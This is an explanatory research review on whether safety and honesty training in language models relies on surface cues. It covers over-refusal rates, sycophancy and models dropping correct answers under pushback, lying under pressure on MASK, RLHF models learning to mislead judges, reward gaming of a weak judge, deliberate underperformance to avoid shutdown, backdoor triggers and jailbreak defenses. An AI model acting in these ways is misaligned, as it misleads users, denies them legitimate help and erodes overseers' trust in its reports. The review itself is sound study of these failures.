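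Separating the effect of model size from that of safety training requires giving models of several sizes the same training. Kim and Kim did this when they extended their comparison of stock refusals and reasons to models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. At every size, including the 3- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, training on answers with a stock refusal raised false refusals, and training on reasons alone led to the fewest.

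## Whether honesty training shows the same pattern

Developers also want safety training to make models honest, but a model could learn shortcuts based on features of the answer as well as the request. It might learn how honest answers sound, or which answers people like to hear, without learning to say what it represents as true.

Honesty in this sense differs from accuracy. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compare a model's statement S, its belief B and the truth T:

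honest: S = B

accurate: B = T

A model's belief, in this sense, is whatever it answers consistently when nothing pushes it to answer otherwise. A model that repeats a myth it has learned is therefore honest, though inaccurate. If it states a fact correctly when asked neutrally but denies it when a denial would help a client, it is dishonest even though its belief is accurate.

The distinction creates a problem for training because people who rate answers see only S, often don't know T, and never see B, so they can reward only what looks honest to them. By contrast, people who label requests as harmful can usually read the harm in the text.

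### How a model might sound honest

One possible surface rule is to add a hedge. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) treats hedges as phrases that fit into any sentence on any topic. A model can therefore learn to insert "probably" regardless of its confidence. Stock disclaimers and a modest tone carry the same risk.

The opposite rule, to sound confident, may earn more reward. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a common bias in reward models against expressed uncertainty. An unbiased reward model should score answers in this order:

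correct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ incorrect but hedged ≥ incorrect

If a reward model scores a direct wrong answer above a hedged one, training a language model on those scores removes hedges where readers most need them. The researchers tested for this bias by adding an expression of uncertainty to the start of existing answers. Their correction raised the scores of hedged answers relative to direct ones in all the reward models, especially when the answer was wrong. When a reward model could already distinguish the right answer from the wrong one, it still scored the direct version higher after the correction. The reward models therefore had some information about correctness that the bias had masked, much as some guard models could detect harmful content but missed it when a refusal sentence was present.

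### Agreement with the user

The best-studied surface rule is to agree with what the user appears to think, which researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants that developers have since replaced. They praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and less when the user claimed to dislike it. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When users questioned correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

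These experiments work like rewording tests, since the question stays the same and only the user's stated opinion changes. But a user's objection is also evidence that the answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives its answer a 95% chance of being right, and users are three times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one. After an objection, the odds that the answer is right fall from 19:1 to 19:3, which is still an 86% chance. A model that weighed the evidence would usually keep such an answer, so Claude 1.3's near-automatic apologies look like a reaction to a cue.

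Newer measurements show a similar reaction. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites work by Laban and colleagues in which asking "are you sure?", without offering an argument or a rival answer, changed 46% of answers on average across ten models and seven tasks. The paper also cites a study that traced sycophancy to a model's late layers overriding a correct internal representation. If that is typical, sycophantic models, like BERT, fail to use information they already have.

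*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) found that a hint about the user's view sometimes moved answers toward that view and sometimes away from it. Some of these changes may be random, and counting them all as sycophancy would exaggerate the effect. A fair measure should compare the changes in each direction.

Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause in people's preferences. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, then used those features to predict which answer people had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6%. People also tended to choose truthful answers.

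The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. On 266 common misconceptions, it scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts.

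Later work attributes less sycophancy to preference data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) rechecked three preference datasets and found that the chosen answers were only somewhat more validating on average than the rejected ones. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after every stage of training in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table averages the results over the three models.

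| What the model did | After pretraining | After supervised training | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up a correct answer under pushback | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Took the user's side on a matter of opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Flattered or spared the user when giving advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Supervised training raised agreement on opinions and flattery in advice more than the other training stages did. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest later increase was in OLMo 3, whose agreement on opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

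If these small models are representative, much sycophancy is present before preference training begins, so the differences between preference training and classifier training do little to prevent it. But only the first row directly concerns honesty, because a model may have no settled view on a political question and can comfort someone without saying anything false.

### Answers that persuade the judge

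A model can also mislead people who have expressed no opinion. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models with reinforcement learning on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

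Training barely improved correctness, but people approved the models' work more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the setup. On the story questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points. The trained models began to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and to write less readable programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

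No list of words could produce a convincing argument about a particular story, but flaws in the training setup are a simpler explanation than the model having learned to work out the truth and hide it from the judge. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* reports from the study's code that the training program cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model received none of the story. When the critics repeated the training, the models gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time.

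A model that cannot see the story cannot know which answer is right, so it cannot be hiding the truth. It had apparently combined a crude rule for choosing an answer with a skilled way of defending it. The critics then supplied the full stories, used a newer model and let it reason step by step, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, so it is unclear whether those results hold, though about a third of the programming prompts were also cut off.

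The corrected experiment suggests that a model is more likely to learn to persuade rather than inform when neither it nor its judge can tell what is true. Versions of o3 kept or broke a promise depending on what they believed a grader wanted, which is better evidence that a model can adapt to its judge.

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) simulated a judge who preferred a lie to the truth about 73% of the time. When a detector reading the model's activations flagged a lie, a better judge took over and preferred the lie only 12% of the time. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception after training on these judges' labels was 34% in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 14% in one with 405 billion. Larger models therefore did better when the labels mostly favored honesty. But a detector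 trained on data from a different source could flag so many honest answers that the method became impractical.

### Statements under pressure

MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs. Each of its 1,500 examples contains a prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance by making it the spokesperson of a company with something to hide. The testers separately ask about the same fact in neutral terms, several times, to see whether the model has a stable belief. A second model extracts the claim from each answer, and the program compares them. The honesty score is

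honesty = 1 − P(lie)

so a model that evades the question does not lose points.

Among the prominent models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, and none was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. When the researchers took GPT-4o out of its role and asked about its earlier answer, its admissions and denials matched the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time, so it could usually identify its false statements once it was no longer under pressure.

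Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. That looks bad for the idea that scale helps, but part of the decline may come from the scoring. A model with no stable belief cannot lie by MASK's definition, and larger models have stable beliefs more often:

P(lie) = P(stable belief) × P(contradicting it, given a stable belief)

Suppose a small model has a stable belief in 50% of cases and contradicts it in 60% of those, so it lies in 30% of all cases. A large model that has a stable belief in 90% of cases and contradicts it in 40% of those lies in 36% of all cases. The large model looks less honest even though it contradicts its beliefs less often when it has them.

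Developers' choices seem to matter more than size. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses private examples, Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scored 95.3, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick scored about 49. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists gpt-oss-120b at 88.3% and its own model, like others it compared, at around 45%. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* found that most of seven newer models still fitted the old downward trend, but two were both highly accurate and much more honest than the trend predicted.

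Reasoning may help too. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that models recommended deception less often when they reasoned, and even less often when they reasoned for longer. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 72.3 to 82.1. More reasoning had no clear effect on o3-mini, which scored 49.7, 48.9 and 46.8 at low, medium and high effort.

It is unclear what rule the failing models follow. Scale Labs estimates that 15–25% of the prompts in most categories, and about half of the disinformation prompts, directly instruct the model to take a false position. A model that lies in response to these may simply be following instructions. With the other prompts, the model has to infer from the situation what would be convenient to say. A model that says whatever the prompt seems to call for would do badly on MASK and would also be sycophantic, but it would have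 to understand a good deal to follow that rule.

### Training a model to confess

Some developers train models to report their own misconduct. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method. After answering, the model writes a separate confession that lists what it should have done and whether it did so. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and the model keeps any reward it earned by cheating on the main task.

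Barak and colleagues expect honesty to be the easiest way to earn the second reward. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task has a 10% chance of passing, while cheating has a 50% chance of fooling the judge. Training then favors cheating. If the model later denies that it cheated, the denial might also fool the judge half the time. If it admits to cheating, however, it can point to the evidence, and training favors the admission if the judge accepts it more than half the time.

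One experiment used a judge that was bad at counting. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, which could fool the judge into thinking they did. Over training, the judge caught fewer failures in the answers, but the accuracy of the confessions approached 100%.

A model could also learn to confess to everything, which would be another surface rule. Barak and colleagues' tests on new kinds of misconduct count against this. When no misconduct had happened, the trained model mostly claimed good behavior or did not raise the subject, as it had before training. It was more likely than before to admit misconduct that had happened, except in a test of deliberate underperformance, where it often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but not that it wanted to avoid a high score.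 Confessions were also less reliable when the model had failed through confusion, presumably because it did not know that it had failed.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports that honesty training generalized even further. Models trained to admit factual mistakes became more willing to admit to hidden objectives. But the researchers had put those objectives in the prompt and told the models to conceal them. A goal learned in training might be harder to draw out.

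Training a model not to lie in the first place has had smaller effects. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) studied agents in situations where honesty conflicted with a business's interests, such as when a customer is owed a refund. In situations not used in training, one model's deception rate fell from 21% to 17–18% after training toward honesty and rose to 23–25% after training toward the business's interests.

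Hopkins and colleagues obtained a result much closer to those for text classifiers. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say, with a single letter, whether they had just lied. They then measured the probability that a model would rate a random lie as more suspect than a random truth, where guessing gives 0.5. Fine-tuning raised this from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training. On other kinds it reached only 0.70–0.75, hardly better than without fine-tuning, and adding more kinds of lie to the training data did not help. Training on one false claim of inability improved results on another, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues infer that the models had learned surface features of each setting. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached 0.98–0.99 without fine-tuning.

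The labels may account for part of the failure. About a quarter changed when a stronger model reviewed them, so some of the "lies" may have been confusion. The form of the answer may also help explain the contrast with confessions. Gemma learned to produce one of two labels, as BERT did, while OpenAI's model had to name what it had done wrong, and a judge could check the claim. Similarly, giving reasons instead of stock refusals made models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But the models and amounts of training differ too much to be sure that the form of the answer made the difference.

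### Telling a reflex from a lie

A model can give up an answer after a bare "are you sure?" without knowing whether the answer was right, but it needs that knowledge to underperform deliberately. In one of their tests, Hopkins and colleagues prompt a chess program with a warning that a rating above 1200 will lead to its shutdown, then ask it to choose between two moves. If the warning only made the model careless, it would still pick the better move about half the time. A model that picked it far less often must have been using information about which move was better, which it could not get from a rule about words in the prompt.

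A cue could still trigger the model's underperformance. Researchers could test this by reversing the incentive in nearly the same words, so that a rating *below* 1200 leads to shutdown. A model that reacts to the mention of shutdown would keep playing badly, while one that understands the incentive would play well.

The wording of answers also needs a control. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a detector the same answers under an honest and a deceptive instruction, so the detector can't use their wording to identify deception. The instructions still differ, though, and a detector might respond to that difference.

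Evidence about what models believe is the weakest part of this research. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue. It may instead have come to represent the sky as green, or have learned the reply as a reflex. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, surveys seven families of models trained to lie. For most of the families, it finds only limited evidence that the models hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about, so many of them are poor test cases. The researchers who trained the models had usually checked only that they made the false statements.

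## Whether training on internal representations removes dependence on cues

Sycophantic models often fail to use information they already have, as do models that answer requests they have internally grouped with harmful ones. One possible reason is that ordinary safety training acts only on outputs, so it doesn't favor refusals based on the model's representation of harm over refusals based on a single word in the request. If that is why refusals depend on wording, representation-targeted training should help, because its objective also acts on activations. Once refusal depends on the representation of harm, the model should still refuse a reworded request if the rewording leaves that representation intact.

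*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) gives this explanation some support. It found that post-training strengthened the components that produce refusals but did not systematically make harmfulness easier to read from a model's activations.

If representation-targeted training made a model keep refusing harmful requests after they were reworded, and output training on the same examples did not, that would be good evidence for the explanation. If representation-targeted training failed, the cause would be unclear. The training might not have created the link, the representation of harm might itself depend on alarming words, or something else, such as a competing goal, might have prevented refusal.

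### Circuit breakers

The best-known method, from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024), targets harmful answers more than harmful requests. It starts with two copies of a safety-trained model, freezes one and trains the other. Both copies read harmful text and ordinary conversations, and the training compares their activations at two layers. For models that already refuse well, the researchers delete the harmful requests and keep only the harmful answers, because a request could trigger a refusal instead of the internal state they want to change.

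The training combines two losses:

rerouting loss = max(0, cosine similarity between the two copies' activations on harmful text)

retain loss = distance between the two copies' activations on ordinary text

At first the copies are identical, so the cosine similarity is 1. Training lowers it toward 0, where the new activations are perpendicular to the old ones. The balance between the losses changes over the run:

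total loss = α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss

Here t is the current step, T is the total number of steps and α sets the overall strength. At the start only the rerouting loss has weight, and by the end the two losses are weighted equally. When the trained model begins to write something harmful, its later layers no longer receive the activations they need to continue, and the answer turns into nonsense or a refusal.

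The average attack success rate across plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral 7B, with almost no loss of general ability. The attack most like a rewording test, in which another model keeps rewriting the request, still succeeded after training 7.5% of the time against Llama 3 and 23.3% against Mistral, the highest rate of any attack on the trained Mistral.

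Even a perfect result would not have confirmed the explanation, because a circuit breaker could stop a harmful answer to a mildly worded request while the model's decision to comply still depended entirely on the wording.

Zou and colleagues also trained separate models on six categories of harm. Each model resisted requests in its own category, but its resistance in other categories depended largely on how similar the harm was to its training data. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over better than training on cybercrime. If the training had acted on a general representation of harm, examples from one category should have protected against all the others.

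Much of the circuit breaker's benefit may come from checking the whole answer. Zou and colleagues trained a small network to read Llama 3's activations at every token and stop the answer if it detected harm. Across five of the test conditions, this detector cut the average attack success rate from 32.6% to 6.8% without changing the model. The circuit breaker cut it to 3.1%. But the attackers did not know about the detector, so it faced an easier test than the circuit breaker did.

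False refusals also rose after the training. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations, Llama 3 refused 6.2% of harmless requests, up from 2.2%, and Mistral refused 3.4%, up from 2.0%. XSTest was not a fair check because the researchers had included it in the ordinary text used for training. Later evaluations also found less robustness than first claimed. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) used stronger attacks on the model's input vectors, and *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) used multi-turn conversations.

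### Latent adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training shows a model altered words. Latent adversarial training alters its activations instead. In the targeted version of Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, each round has three steps:

1. Take a harmful request that comes with both a refusal and a harmful answer.
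2. Search for a small change to the request's activations that makes the harmful answer as likely as possible.
3. Keep that change in place and update the model's weights to make the refusal likely again.

In symbols, the search finds the change δ, no larger than a fixed limit, that minimizes

loss(harmful answer, given activations + δ)

and the update then lowers

loss(refusal, given activations + δ)

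The researchers changed activations at four layers and mixed in ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

This method suits cases where the cues are unknown, because nobody has to guess them in advance. If an alarming word triggers refusal by activating some internal feature, the search can cancel that feature, much as if the user had left the word out. Training then favors any other basis for refusing.

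The clearest demonstration comes from Sheshadri and colleagues, who used five models that other researchers had trained to behave harmfully whenever a prompt contained a secret trigger phrase. They tried to remove this behavior without using the phrase, and scored the results with a reward model that gives higher scores to safer answers. One model scored −12.9 when the trigger was present. Direct preference optimization raised this only to −8.7, but combining it with latent adversarial training raised it to 2.7. The other models also improved much more with the combination. Latent adversarial training can therefore weaken the effect of a surface cue even when the cue is absent from that training. But an alarming word may be harder to separate from harm than a trigger phrase, because it is often part of what the request means, while the phrase is an arbitrary addition.

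The full method also made Llama 3 8B more resistant to jailbreaks. Attacks in which another model rewrote the requests succeeded 8.9% of the time before any further training. Ordinary refusal training raised the rate to 14.3%, while the full method lowered it to 3.3%. The full method included adversarial changes to the model's input vectors as well, so latent training may not account for all of the improvement. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in a style similar to the harmful ones, though its score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

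Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak this model manually, for instance by presenting a dangerous request as a question about history. Past-tense requests had also jailbroken GPT-4o, probably for the same reason. A model can resist many changes to its activations and still misclassify the kind of question it is answering. These experiments, like those on circuit breakers, date from 2024 and used small models.

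### Linking harmfulness to refusal

HARC (Chua et al., July 2026) follows the proposed explanation most closely. The harmfulness and refusal directions are largely separate in some layers, so a jailbreak can suppress one signal and leave the other intact. HARC trains the model so that harmful requests activate both.

The method first measures how closely the model's activations align with each direction, using cosine similarity. Call the two results h for harmfulness and r for refusal. The training then adds these losses:

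loss on a harmful request = max(0, 0.5 − h) + max(0, 0.5 − r)

loss on a harmless request = max(0, h) + max(0, r)

When a jailbreak gives the model a persona, a harmful request might have h = 0.6 and r = 0.1. The harmfulness signal is already strong enough, so the whole loss of 0.4 comes from the refusal signal, which training then raises. The method applies the same losses to the first 32 tokens of the answer, in case the harm becomes apparent only there. It also trains the model to write refusals and penalizes drift from the model's original behavior on harmless conversations. It remeasures the directions every 200 steps because training moves them.

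The formula raises each of the two signals separately on harmful examples, so they become linked only if the model comes to produce them together. A model could also lower the loss by detecting whatever wording the harmful examples share.

Chua and colleagues ran HARC on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and removed parts of the objective to see what each contributed. The harm scores below are a judge's average ratings of answers to rewritten requests, rescaled so that 0 is a safe answer and 1 is full compliance.

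| Training objective | Llama: harm score | Llama: XSTest false refusals | Qwen: harm score | Qwen: XSTest false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.470 | 10.9% | 0.748 | 9.1% |
| Refusal text | 0.047 | 23.9% | 0.157 | 33.9% |
| Refusal text and drift penalty | 0.180 | 6.5% | 0.350 | 9.6% |
| Both, plus internal losses (HARC) | 0.060 | 3.5% | 0.140 | 2.6% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because they differ only in the internal losses. Adding these losses cut the harm score by more than half in both models and also reduced false refusals. The harmless training examples were ordinary conversations, so the models had not practiced on requests like those in XSTest. Both drops are what we would expect if HARC had made refusal depend more on harm and less on words.

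Training on refusal text alone protected the models about as well against rewritten requests as training with internal losses did, but it made them refuse far more harmless requests. Tests using only attacks would not have shown this advantage of the internal losses.

Chua and colleagues also compared HARC with six baselines, including the original models. HARC lowered Llama's harm score, averaged over four attacks, from 0.430 to 0.092. Direct preference optimization and RepBend, another representation-targeted method, lowered it further, to 0.067 and 0.078, but they made Llama refuse 48.8% and 87.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Circuit breakers lowered Llama's score to 0.120 but Qwen's only from 0.632 to 0.509, even after longer training. Chua and colleagues retrained the competing methods themselves, so the original developers might have gotten better results.

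HARC also lowered harm scores in larger models, but it increased their false refusals. Llama-3.1-70B's average harm score fell from 0.618 to 0.064, and Qwen-2.5-72B's from 0.523 to 0.148. On CoCoNot, a second test of false refusals, the rate rose from 2.0% to 7.4% for Llama and from 2.7% to 14.8% for Qwen. Chua and colleagues describe these rates as close to the originals, but Qwen's is more than five times its original rate.

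The attack prompts came from existing collections and were not designed to defeat HARC. Hiding a request in computer code remained the most effective attack on all four models. Before training, such requests had activated neither direction much, so HARC had little to amplify.

### An explicit safety judgment

Developers can train a signal into a model instead of relying on one it has already learned. Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, argue that models learn the safety judgment only implicitly in ordinary training, and that other goals such as tone and style can outweigh it. They add a special token at the beginning of the input and train the model to use it to classify the request, together with the answer so far, as harmful or harmless.

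The model repeats this classification at selected points while it writes. Later tokens can draw on the special token's activations, and if the label changes to "harmful" and stays that way for a few steps, the system inserts the beginning of a refusal, which the model completes with a reason. Checking often at first and less often later worked about as well as checking at every token, and added less than 20% overhead compared with running the model without checks. *Any-Depth Alignment* has a similar aim but needs no new classifier, since it uses the signal that reappears when someone inserts the marker for an assistant's turn.

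On Llama-2-7B, attacks succeeded up to 93% of the time after ordinary supervised training, but less than 1% of the time with Li and Kim's method. Repeated checking clearly helps with answers that begin badly, but it doesn't remove the problem of cues, because it turns part of safety training into the kind of task on which BERT learned shortcuts. Li and Kim took their harmful requests from one dataset and their harmless ones from two others, so any difference in style between the datasets could help the classifier.

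They also used the guard model Llama Guard 3 to label text for an optional earlier stage of training. They report that this model sometimes classifies text as harmful based on sensitive keywords alone, so they had GPT-4 recheck the answers it flagged in their tests. The earlier stage brought only small gains, which they attribute to the imperfect labels. They measured safety only by the attack success rate, which would not reveal an increase in false refusals.

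### Spreading refusal without losing control of it

Making refusal depend on an internal signal may also make refusal easier to disable. In September 2026, Nguyen and colleagues described three properties that developers might want together: refusal does not depend on a few components, changes made for safety leave general ability intact, and small local edits can correct mistakes. None of the methods they tested achieved all three.

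They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: on plain answers, on answers preceded by reasoning about safety, and with a preference method called ORPO. The ORPO models resisted jailbreaks best. On one large set, attacks succeeded against them 3.4–21.8% of the time, compared with 35.3–47.8% for the models trained on plain answers. But each ORPO model refused about a third of XSTest's harmless prompts. Because ORPO needs pairs of answers, they trained those models on a different selection of examples, which may account for some of the results.

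In Gemma, both ORPO and plain training spread refusal fairly evenly over many components, which made it hard to correct locally. When the researchers altered one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), the others apparently compensated. Shifting whole layers away from the refusal direction worked better. It cut the ORPO model's false refusals from 31.2% to 20.4%, with only a slight rise in successful attacks.

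The same kind of shift toward refusal lowered the accuracy of the Llama model trained on plain answers from 35.5% to zero on general knowledge questions, while Gemma's accuracy hardly changed. Refusal and general ability evidently overlap much more in Llama than in Gemma, so a method that acts on activations may need adjusting for each model.

All three training methods act only on outputs, so these results do not show that training that targets representations must face the same trade-off. HARC seems to face part of it, however. By changing only the harmfulness and refusal directions, it leaves general ability almost unchanged, but fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples is enough to undo it. Chua and colleagues attribute both results to how little of the model HARC changes.

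### Whether the harm signal is itself a cue detector

Training on internal representations would do little to reduce dependence on cues if the internal signal it relied on detected alarming words. It would instead make refusal depend more strongly on the same wording.

*False Sense of Security* gives reason to doubt that training on internal representations removes dependence on cues. It tested probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Probes on seven models were at least 98% accurate on new requests from the datasets used in training. But probes tested on AdvBench after training on one of two other sets of harmful requests recognized between 0.4% and 43% of its openly harmful requests. Probes on the largest models did no better than those on small ones.

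To test what the probes had learned, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of requests with something innocent but kept the sentence structure. The probes correctly classified only 8–37% of these requests as harmless. Accuracy rose to 83–100% when GPT-4o also rephrased the requests, so the probes had relied on sentence structure. They also relied on words, since they wrongly flagged 40–80% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

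However, a probe is a small classifier, and it can learn a shortcut from its training data even when the activations contain a sound representation of harm. The models may still have had such a representation despite these failures. But the failures show that contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones is an unreliable way to find it, and HARC begins with such a contrast.

Two results suggest that the harmfulness direction detects more than words. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, harmless requests that models had wrongly refused still resembled other harmless requests internally. In Llama, rewritten harmful requests produced an even lower harmfulness signal than harmless requests before HARC, but moved close to the plainly harmful ones afterward. The rewritten requests still lacked alarming wording, so the signal must have come to reflect something else, which could be harm or the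 typical style of a rewritten request.

A model might also learn to satisfy the internal measurement without becoming safer. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (2026) trains reasoning models with a reward for agreement between two safety scores, one read from the activations and one given to the written answer:

reward = 1 − |internal score − answer score|

If the answer scores 0.9 and the activations score 0.3, the reward is 0.4. The method is meant to prevent safe answers that hide unsafe reasoning, and the paper offers a proof that it does under certain assumptions. But any change in the activations that raises the internal score to 0.9 also raises the reward to 1. The proof is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the scorer is reliable, and the scorer could have learned cues like those that misled the probes.

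### The rewording test that would settle it

A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same examples, with the same drift penalty. One copy would receive only output training, and the other would also receive the internal losses. Researchers would then give both copies harmful and harmless requests, each in alarming and neutral wording, while keeping the real-world setting the same.

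Suppose both copies refuse 95% of the harmful requests in alarming wording. If the output-trained copy refuses 60% of the same requests in neutral wording and the copy trained with internal losses refuses 90%, the internal losses have removed most of the dependence on wording, provided that the second copy also answers at least as many of the harmless requests in alarming wording as the first. Otherwise, it may just have become more cautious.

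Measuring the harmfulness signal on the neutral versions would make a failure easier to interpret. The signal should be measured along a direction computed from separate requests with matched vocabulary, so that it doesn't just reflect alarming words.

| Harmfulness signal after neutral rewording | Refusal after neutral rewording | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high | Stays high | Refusal depends on a representation of harm that survives rewording |
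| Stays high | Falls | Training did not link the representation to refusal, or another goal outweighed it |
| Falls | Falls | The representation itself depended on wording |
| Falls | Stays high | Refusal depends on something else, such as general caution |

Nobody appears to have published such a test of models trained with circuit breakers, latent adversarial training or HARC. The closest tests are attacks that rewrite requests, but these can change the setting and apparent purpose as well as the wording. Golchin and Wetter designed their rewordings to preserve every relevant detail of the original request, so running them on these models would be an easy first step. A failure would be hard to interpret, though, because the rewordings also add invented settings.
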